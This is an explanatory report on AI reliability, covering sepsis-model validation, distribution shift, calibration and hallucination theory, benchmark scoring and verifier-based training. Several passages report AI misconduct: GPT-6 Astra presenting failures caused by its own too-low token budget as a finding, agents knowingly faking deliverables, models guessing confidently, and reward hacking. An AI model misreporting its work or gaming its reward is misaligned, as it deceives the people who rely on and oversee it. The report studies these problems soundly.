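Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals and health systems use, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

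In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert level the team examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%). It raised an alarm in 6,971 stays (18%), and about 12% of those alarms were correct. Alarms would be most useful for patients whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time, but the model identified only 183 of those patients.

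Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had taken its sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician acted, such as by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and they sometimes miss it. The Michigan team used a definition of sepsis closer to the one federal health agencies use, and left out scores for patients the model flagged only after a clinician had stepped in.

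Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh thought Epic's own analysis used a less meaningful definition but was not wrong. Because the two sides scored the model against different definitions, the drop from about 0.8 to 0.63 can't be attributed only to a failure to transfer to a new hospital. Location still seems to matter. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside evaluations of the original model have produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

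Epic released a second version in 2022 that uses a clinical definition of sepsis and allows each hospital to tune the model on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. To catch 60% of cases, one system had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37, so the same score meant different things in different places. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of alarms were correct. Because Epic changed the definition, the algorithm and the local tuning together, the comparison can't show which change helped most. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

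### What broad pretraining changed

Most of the models above learned one task from one fairly narrow dataset. Developers now usually start with a model that has already learned from an enormous, varied collection of images or text. The BiT column in the table shows an early benefit, with 55.5% accuracy on pixelated photographs compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50. However, copies of BiT still differed from one another, and on changed contrast and ObjectNet they differed more than copies of ResNet-50 did.

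Part of the benefit comes from turning unfamiliar cases into familiar ones. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) observe that web image collections already contain plenty of blurred and pixelated pictures, so a good score on the old corruption tests no longer proves that a model can handle something new. They designed six distortions that should be very rare online, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. They compared 58 vision models with 19 people, who sorted the images into 16 categories in a laboratory.

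The best models matched or beat the best person on most of the distortions, although people still did better on the most severe version of one that breaks the image into bent vertical lines. A few years earlier, people had been far ahead on tests of this kind. The models' results are good evidence that unfamiliar inputs don't always hurt machines more than people, at least where the right answer stays fixed. But the pretrained models still lost accuracy on distorted images. One that scored 99.8% on undistorted photographs scored 88.2% on the distortion it handled best and 24.6% on the stickers. Training on the same distortions raised its score on the stickers to 67.4%, so the images contained usable information that the model had not been using.

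Geirhos and colleagues predicted in 2020 that larger datasets would not eliminate shortcuts, and work on tissue samples has so far supported them. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined models pretrained on large numbers of microscope images. The models' internal representations predicted which medical centre had prepared a sample more accurately than they predicted the type of cancer. Classifiers built on these models tended to err by confusing a sample with others from the same centre, much as the pneumonia detector had relied on hospital tokens. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a later comparison of 20 such models, in which those with more training data were generally more robust but none was fully robust.

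Language models face covariate shift when new users ask for different things. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) took pretrained models and trained them further on real requests from one period, place or group of users. They then tested each model on requests from a different period, place or group, and compared its answers with those of a twin trained on matching requests. An automated judge preferred the twin's answer in 73% of comparisons on average. This figure doesn't measure how much worse the first model's answers were, and many of the losses may have been narrow. The models were also small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the largest systems.

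### When the right answer itself changes

More data of the same kind can fill gaps in P(x), but it can also make an outdated answer harder to displace. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, collected 512 medical questions on which Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, had changed its conclusion. In 2011, for example, Cochrane found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but by 2019 it had concluded that they may help a little. Most of the new conclusions were published before the models' training data ended, but older reviews had had more time to spread across the web. In the one training collection the researchers could search, the number of mentions fell almost steadily from older reviews to newer ones.

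The eight models they tested gave the outdated answer 32% to 41% of the time, but each question had only three possible answers, so random guessing would produce the outdated one about a third of the time. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence from 721 questions on which official guidelines had changed. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1%. It chose either of two other plausible but wrong answers only 2.9% of the time, so most of its mistakes were recommendations that had once been correct. Accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines instead of dropping suddenly at the date the training data ended, which fits the idea that newer advice appears in fewer texts.

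Software changes in this way too, despite being a fairly controlled domain. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 25% to 38% of the calls models wrote to eight Python libraries used functions the libraries' developers had marked as obsolete. A programmer can often catch these by running the code, because an obsolete function tends to produce a warning or an error, whereas a doctor who follows an outdated guideline gets no such message.

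Pretraining cannot supply an answer that changed after the training data ended. But a modern language model can apply a new rule included in its input, which the classifiers of the 2010s mostly could not do. If the expense system receives the current meal policy with each claim, the right answer for each combination of claim and policy stays the same, and nobody has to retrain the model when the limit changes. This turns the concept drift into a covariate shift, because the policy is now a part of x that varies. In Majumdar's terms, the date or the policy was recoverable context that the input had lacked.

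The remedy depends on the system finding and following the new rule. When Guan and colleagues gave models search tools, the effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of about 3% to a gain of about 14%. The remedy also depends on someone having written the rule down. A finance department announces a new meal limit, but social norms often change without an announcement, and a system can then learn the new answer only from people's recent judgements.

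## Confident wrong answers, 2020 to 2026

A model that has missed a change in the rules gives the outdated answer as fluently as a correct one. A wrong output with no sign of doubt is a *confident error*. Language models also make confident errors about facts that never changed, and researchers call these plausible falsehoods *hallucinations*. Since about 2020, researchers have distinguished hallucinations that contradict the user's input, such as a wrong count of the letters in a word, from those that contradict the training data or the outside world, such as an invented birthday.

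### What calibration measures

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose two systems each answer 1,000 questions and give each answer a confidence of 60%, 80% or 95%.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right, system A | Right, system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 120 (60%) | 90 (45%) |
| 80% | 300 | 240 (80%) | 195 (65%) |
| 95% | 500 | 475 (95%) | 400 (80%) |

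System A is calibrated, and system B is overconfident by 15 percentage points at every level. If each gives 500 answers with 95% confidence, someone who accepts those answers and checks the rest will let through 25 errors from A and 100 from B.

A system can be well calibrated without being useful. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

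### Before and after training on human preferences

On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read a model's confidence from the probability it gives to each letter. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 in 2023, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprinted the results. The *base model*, which had only learned to predict text, was well calibrated, but the model was no longer well calibrated after reinforcement learning, which included training on people's preferences between answers.

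Text prediction and reinforcement learning reward different things. Suppose a model faces many two-option questions that look alike to it, and A is right in 80% of them. In text prediction, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. The average penalty is 0.50 if the model puts 80% on A, but 0.93 if it puts 99% on A, because the penalty is then much larger whenever A is wrong. Text prediction therefore favours the accurate probability. Reinforcement learning rewards the answer itself, so the model gets the most reward by choosing A every time, and its probability for A can drift towards 100%.

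The GPT-4 result covers one model and one format, and it does not mean that preference training made the answers less true. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which such training reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. A model can make fewer errors while its confidence becomes a less reliable guide to which answers are wrong.

Models that state their confidence in words have also done badly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that most had calibration errors above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, at a time when no model had reached 30% accuracy. They add that calibration error is a poor measure of hallucination, because a model that was always wrong and always stated 0% confidence would have a perfect score.

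### From generating to classifying

The 2025 paper and its 2026 successor, by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, explain why a base model produces falsehoods even if its training data contain none. They compare writing a true statement with the simpler task of recognising one. A model that cannot tell true statements from false ones will also write false ones, and the theorem quantifies how many.

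Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Then set a classification test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors drawn evenly from E. Any language model can take this test. Count it as answering "valid" when it gives a text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and "error" otherwise. The theorem is

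err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

- err is the share of the model's own output that is false.
- m is the share of items it gets wrong in the classification test.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, which is small when there are many ways to be wrong.
- δ is the difference between the probability the model gives to all texts above the threshold, taken together, and the share of the training distribution that those texts make up.

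The factor of 2 comes from the test's half-and-half design. A false text that the model rates above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test but at least 1/|E| of what the model writes. Valid texts below the threshold lead to errors less directly. If δ is small, the model must put about as much probability below the threshold as the training distribution does. The valid texts there can have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest must be on false texts.

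Suppose users ask equally often for the birthdays of 1,000 people. The model has learned 800 of them. For each of the other 200, it guesses evenly among 365 days. When each question has its own answers, the theorem uses the ratio of valid to wrong answers per question, which is 1/364 here if "I don't know" is not an option. Each of the 200 true dates has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies it as wrong. These dates make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so m is 10%. Since δ is zero, the bound is 20% − 0.3%, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%.

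Pretraining keeps δ small. If the model gave too little probability to the texts above the threshold, multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, and training would normally make that change. A small δ is a much weaker kind of calibration than the one in the table, since it concerns the probability of whole texts at a single threshold. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but it predicts human text badly, so its δ is large. Any model that avoids errors on facts it could not have learned must be miscalibrated in this sense, which is why Kalai and Vempala, two of the same researchers, titled an earlier paper *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

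### Facts that appear once

The bound is useful only if someone can estimate how many facts a model has had no chance to learn. Alan Turing found a way to do this for any random sample, using the share of items that occur exactly once to estimate the probability that the next item will be new. This works because an item removed at random from the sample would be new to the rest only if it had no duplicate.

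For arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, Kalai and colleagues estimate a base model's error rate from the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Einstein's birthday appears many times, but an ordinary person's may appear only once, in an obituary.

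The full bound is lower than this approximation because it also subtracts δ, a small term that depends on the number of possible wrong answers, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million.

Rare facts are also only one cause of hallucination. Authors and publishers mention books and articles in many places, so few references should appear just once, but language models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Models can also miscount letters because they receive text as tokens rather than separate letters. DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, receives "DEEPSEEK" as four tokens, "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", and in ten trials it counted two or three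 Ds. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

Developers could in principle use the training that follows pretraining to teach models to admit ignorance. Yet DeepSeek-V3, asked for Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". In his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala applied the same reasoning to training and said that penalising "I don't know" as heavily as an error destroys calibration.

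Nine of the ten prominent benchmarks reviewed in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has an AI model grade replies on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user should get 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations can get 5 or 6, so admitting uncertainty may score lower than making up an answer.

Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor the one that guesses more. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, so it ranks higher on accuracy despite making nearly four times as many errors. A separate run in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* showed the same pattern. But when the instructions told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right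 and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini's earlier lead came from its readiness to guess.

### A price for wrong answers

Their remedy is to charge for errors. Choose a threshold t, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deduct t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper has 2, a misprint that the 2026 version corrects.) A model that is 60% sure can expect −0.6 points from answering and should decline, whereas one that is 90% sure can expect +0.6. At t = 0.5 the cost is 1, and at t = 0.9 it is 9.

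Exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and hold back when it isn't. They tested the idea on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using a simple method to reduce hallucination in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. With ordinary questions, this cut errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models, for example from 49% to 36% for Grok 4, so a developer who cared about accuracy rankings would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the method raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero. At zero, the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of declining.

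The models were also overconfident. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered, when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, even though the question stated the penalty.

This is good evidence that accuracy rankings discourage a useful fix. It doesn't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from those rankings, since no one trained two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. Choosing t is also harder outside a test. Users rarely state a threshold, and the right one varies, because wrongly expanding an acronym does far less harm than giving the wrong capacity limit for a lift.

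### The claim that hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They assume that a function f gives the one correct output for each input, and they define a language model as any program that always produces an output. The model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's on at least one input.

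The proof uses a *diagonal argument*, a method the mathematician Georg Cantor devised to compare infinite sets. Every model at every stage of training can be listed as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The function f is then constructed so that its output differs from h₀'s for s₀, from h₁'s for s₁, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one input. If f's output for each input also differs from the outputs of all earlier models in the list, every model is wrong about infinitely many inputs.

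The theorem holds for any architecture and any amount of data, but it uses a ground truth built to defeat the models. It proves that no program can learn every possible truth from examples, but does not establish how often a model will be wrong about the questions people ask. Infinitely many errors can still be rare, just as there are infinitely many square numbers but they make up only 0.1% of the numbers up to a million. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) takes this position in its title.

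Xu and colleagues also list more natural problems that some models cannot solve. One is to list every string of a given length that can be made from two characters. At length 40 there are more than a trillion strings, too many for any current model to write. But a model can say that the list is too long, or write a short program that produces it, and neither reply is a hallucination in the everyday sense.

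Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a system that answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Xu and colleagues accept the principle, writing that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also say that their main theorem does not apply to models that receive information about the ground-truth function f from outside sources such as databases.

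The results are compatible because they make different assumptions. Kalai and colleagues assume a model that imitates its training text closely, and estimate how often it will be wrong about facts it had too little chance to learn. Xu and colleagues assume a model that must eventually answer questions beyond its training examples, and show that it will fail for some possible truth. Neither result applies to a system that can decline to answer, but such a system may decline often. Kalai and colleagues cite work on this trade-off by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and others, which shows that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

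### Error and abstention rates in late 2026

Newer models get more facts right and decline questions more sensibly, but the best of them still guess often. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a factual recall test from the independent evaluation company Artificial Analysis, covers fields such as law, health and software. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not right. Missing figures in the table were calculated from each model's accuracy and net score. Results for the two older models come from earlier editions of the test.

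| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it, so the versions are not directly comparable. Fable 5.2 had the highest net score of any model, which is more impressive given the harder question set. But when it lacked the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time.

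Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had hallucination rates of 4%. Neither had one of the top three net scores, the lowest of which was 64, so neither can have answered more than about two-thirds of the questions correctly. A model may also have a low rate because it knows little and declines to answer nearly every question, which probably explains the 8% rate of LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. Which kind of model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With no penalty, Fable 5.2 would score highest, but at t = 0.9 it would lose more points for wrong answers than it gained for right ones.

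Progress is also uneven within one company. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos 5.1 model declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

Models make fewer errors in everyday use than on these tests, partly because they can look things up. In real ChatGPT conversations with web browsing, 4.8% of responses from GPT-5's reasoning version contained a major false claim, compared with 22.0% for the earlier o3, according to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

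### When there is no fact to be calibrated to

These rates and the theorems all depend on someone being able to mark an answer right or wrong. *Innovation* (2026) observes that in the framework of Kalai and Vempala, a fact is a statement that the training distribution contains. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia. The definition works for birthdays, but it would also make every correct new scientific idea a hallucination.

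For much open-ended work, nobody could separate V from E beforehand. A model could assign a 70% probability to a client accepting a logo, and a researcher could check such forecasts over many clients. But each forecast would be about one person's reaction and would be little guide to whether the logo is good. Where no authority has ruled, as with Hart's toy car in the park, there is not yet an outcome to forecast.

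Missing context causes a similar difficulty. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Every sentence in the answer may be true. They define an error using only the question and the answer, so this misunderstanding does not count as one, and they leave extending the definition to hidden context for later work.

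The problem is worse for long answers. Kalai and colleagues count a biography with one falsehood as an error, the same as a biography with twenty. If a report makes 50 independent claims and each has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only about 60%. A model that answers only when it is more than 75% confident would therefore have to decline the whole report, although a person would want it with the doubtful claims marked.

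The hardest errors to catch are in how a system frames a problem, because every later step can be correct within the wrong frame. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress, found one in October 2026 when it gave AI agents work that its own staff do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models met about two-thirds of the criteria that the institute applies to employees. One task was to run a pilot experiment on other language models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the limit on how much text each model could produce (the token budget) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although its own setup had caused them.

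The 22% figure was accurate, but the mistake was in how it was interpreted. A fact-check would have passed the figure, and high stated confidence in it would have been justified. Answering twice and comparing the results might not have helped either, since two attempts with the same budget would probably agree. Rerunning the experiment with a larger budget would have exposed the problem with little effort, but only if GPT-6 Astra had first suspected the setup. A failed unit test gives a programmer a reason for suspicion, but here the only warning was the missing answers, which looked like data.

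Human researchers also make this kind of mistake, and a single case cannot show how often they or AI systems make it. Hong and colleagues describe it as a misreading, which is different from the cases in which agents knowingly fake a deliverable. The case is a clear example of a confident error that better factual knowledge would not prevent.

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who had early access to Claude Fable 5.2, thinks such failures are now the main kind. In November he wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) that the model's remaining weaknesses were "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which made them harder to describe. That is one experienced user's impression, and a model that gets 12% of hard recall questions wrong still makes simple errors. Both observations can be true if the errors mostly disappear when the model can consult sources and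 check its work, as it did for Mollick.

In one test, Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model built a website covering 35 major works, using critic agents to review the wording and fact-checking agents to compare the claims with the sources. Mollick and other AI models found no major factual errors. But the first version was joyless, and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. When he asked why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, the model wrote confident interpretations that took no account of what Auden had said about the poems. Mollick was unsure whether to blame the model's taste, a weakness in its abilities or his own failure to specify what he wanted. The model fixed each problem within minutes, but it had not detected any of them until he pointed them out.

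## Training on answers that can be checked, 2024 to 2026

Fable 5.2 improved its literature course each time Mollick told it what was wrong. For mathematics and code, a verifier can supply corrections automatically, millions of times, during training. Developers have relied heavily on this method since 2024, and it probably explains much about which abilities have grown fastest.

### How a verifier trains a model

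Training with verifiable rewards uses a verifier to pass or fail each of the model's attempts at a task, then makes attempts like those that passed more likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two pass, earning a reward of 1 each while the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.25. A common method, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, subtracts this average from each reward, giving +0.75 for a pass and −0.25 for a failure. It then rescales these numbers and makes each attempt more or less likely in proportion. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem, so developers need tasks that the model solves only some of the time. The verifier usually checks only the final answer, so an attempt that reaches it through two mistakes that cancel out gets full credit.

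In the notation of Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, training looks for the θ that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

- θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and π_θ for the probabilities it gives to possible responses.
- x is a task from the training set, and y is a response that the model writes to it.
- r(x, y) is the reward, which is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. E is the average over tasks and responses.
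- KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model π_ref, usually the same model before this stage of training. The number β sets how much that movement costs.

When β is zero, the objective is the average pass rate. When β is above zero, the best trade-off for a single task multiplies the odds of passing by e^(1/β). For example, a model that passes 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9. If β is 0.5, the ideal result of training multiplies those odds by about 7.4, which raises the pass rate to 45%. But if a model has no chance of passing, its odds are zero and remain zero when multiplied.

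### Why mathematics moved first

Mathematicians nearly always agree on whether a proof is correct, even when they disagree about which problems are interesting. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, gives this agreement as one of three reasons why AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics. The others are that a proof needs no laboratory or data from the physical world, and that an enormous mathematical literature is available digitally. Tao thinks AI companies put mathematics ahead of other applications because it has all three features.

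The strictest verifier in mathematics is a proof checker such as Lean. A person or a model writes the proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks it. The presentation *Lean* explains that the kernel is the only part anyone has to trust. Several independent versions of the kernel exist. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

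AI made fast progress in mathematics in 2026. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and on August 1 the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026). On August 28 it began training a new internal model. By September 5 that model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down and carries a million-dollar prize. The agents took about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to put the proof into Lean, according to the company's account in Willison (2026), *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the new model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems by September 21.

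On October 6, OpenAI released 372 further results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. In a unique game, each variable takes one of a fixed number of values, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. If some assignment satisfies every constraint, a computer can easily find it by trying each value for one variable and following the consequences. The problem becomes hard when even the best assignment violates a few constraints. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) proves that for any ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, given enough possible values, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some assignment satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints from games in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction δ. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every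 problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows a fast method for solving any NP-hard problem.

The conjecture matters because it limits how closely some problems can be approximated. Suppose a city wants cameras at as few junctions as possible, with a camera on at least one end of every street. A simple method never uses more than twice the minimum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard, and OpenAI's model also proved this directly.

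Lean has checked the proof of the conjecture, but not every result in the release. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts and patched 14 because of sign errors, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

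These proofs are the clearest evidence that AI advances fastest where someone can check the answer, though they are weaker evidence about why. OpenAI's announcement does not describe how the company trained the model, and mathematics has the other two advantages Tao identifies as well as a verifier. Tao also points out that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved, despite enormous spending on computing.

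The Unique Games paper is a better comparison because the same model produced both the argument and the writing. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, read the paper the night it was released, and Aaronson (2026) published her reactions in *The Mathocalypse*. She found it "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", with citations that were often irrelevant. Although Lean can confirm a proof, no verifier can test whether a specialist will be able to follow the explanation.

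### How original the proofs are

Moshkovitz also reported that the proof invents "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". In proofs of this kind, a code rewrites a value as a long string so that a few random checks will reveal most errors. She recognised neither of the two standard codes in it and still suspected that a more natural proof existed. This counts strongly against the view that language models can only rearrange arguments they have read. Human mathematicians were close to similar results, though. Dor Minzer of MIT and two graduate students had proved a weaker relative of the conjecture, also with a new code. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) recounts that they rushed out a 95-page manuscript on September 14, after rumours of OpenAI's result reached Minzer.

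The origin of the ideas for Navier–Stokes is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on related problems for almost a year and had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. According to Buckmaster, whom Willison quotes, OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but OpenAI did not answer his question about training.

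This kind of training could produce answers that nobody would ever see from the starting model, even though it only raises the probability of responses the model could already write. Some of those responses are too improbable to appear in practice, and training in many small rounds can build on each improvement. Yin and colleagues have some evidence on this from small models. They gave each model 32 attempts at each of 90 problems from a hard school competition. The starting model solved 33.3% of the problems at least once, and a version trained with a verifier on mathematics solved 38.9%, so training seems to have brought a few more problems within reach. On the 2026 exam alone, the starting model did better, solving 36.7% compared with 30.0% for the trained one. Each exam has only 30 problems, so neither difference is strong evidence.

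*The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (Tao, 2026) quotes a report in which the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences expects people to remain essential for identifying promising questions and providing key ideas. The prediction about key ideas already looks doubtful, because the central idea in the Unique Games proof came from the model. The prediction about questions fits the evidence better. A proof checker can confirm that a result is true, but not that it is worth knowing. In this case, Khot chose the question in 2002, and hundreds of papers had established that it was worth answering.

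### What a written reward leaves out

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control. *Goodhart's law* is now usually simplified to say that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Tao similarly says that the number of problems people solved was a fair proxy for the health of mathematics while proofs were scarce. Now that AI makes proofs abundant, Tao thinks that pursuing solutions alone does harm. Cohn (2026) likewise argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that the purpose of academic mathematics is understanding, and that answers without understanding leave people unable to work out what to ask next.

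Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the effect in language models in 2022. They used one large scoring model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate its scores. Then they trained a language model to get high scores from one of the small models. The small model's scores kept rising, while the large model's rose at first, peaked and then fell. An imperfect reward is therefore useful up to a point, but optimising for it too hard makes the results worse.

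*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield, uses the economics of contracts to explain why rewards are imperfect. It compares a reward function to an employment contract. No contract covers everything, because the parties cannot foresee every circumstance, and some things they care about are too costly to describe or impossible to prove in court. Contracts still work because people fill the gaps from shared norms, which law and reputation help enforce.

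Suppose a firm pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and a vase that the contract doesn't mention is in the way. A human worker will walk around it, since everyone understands that the job does not include breaking the firm's property. A robot whose reward counts only boxes will knock the vase over if that saves time. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but it won't cover the next obstacle, which may be a sleeping dog. On this view, every written reward leaves out terms that people would supply for themselves, even when the designer is careful.

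The argument is somewhat weaker for language models. The robot in the example has no norms, whereas a model trained on human writing has absorbed many and can explain why nobody should smash a vase. The KL penalty helps preserve these norms by keeping the model close to one that imitates human writing. However, a model that can explain a norm may still violate it when the reward favours something else.

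A carefully written mathematical specification can miss part of what people meant, even when it sets the terms of a million-dollar prize. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof seems eligible for the money only through a "controversial loophole". Lean confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but mathematicians have to argue out among themselves whether this was the question that mattered.

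### Substitutes for a verifier

Where no verifier exists, developers need another source of reward. The oldest of the main substitutes is a *reward model*, also called a preference model. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a model to give each response a score that predicts those choices. In the usual form, the probability that people prefer A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)), where s_A and s_B are the two scores. If A scores two points higher than B, about 88% of people should prefer A. The reward model can then score any response to any request, but it has learned what people tend to prefer, which includes length, tidy formatting and a confident tone. A language model in training may be able to raise its score more easily by supplying those than by becoming more helpful, a problem researchers call *reward hacking*.

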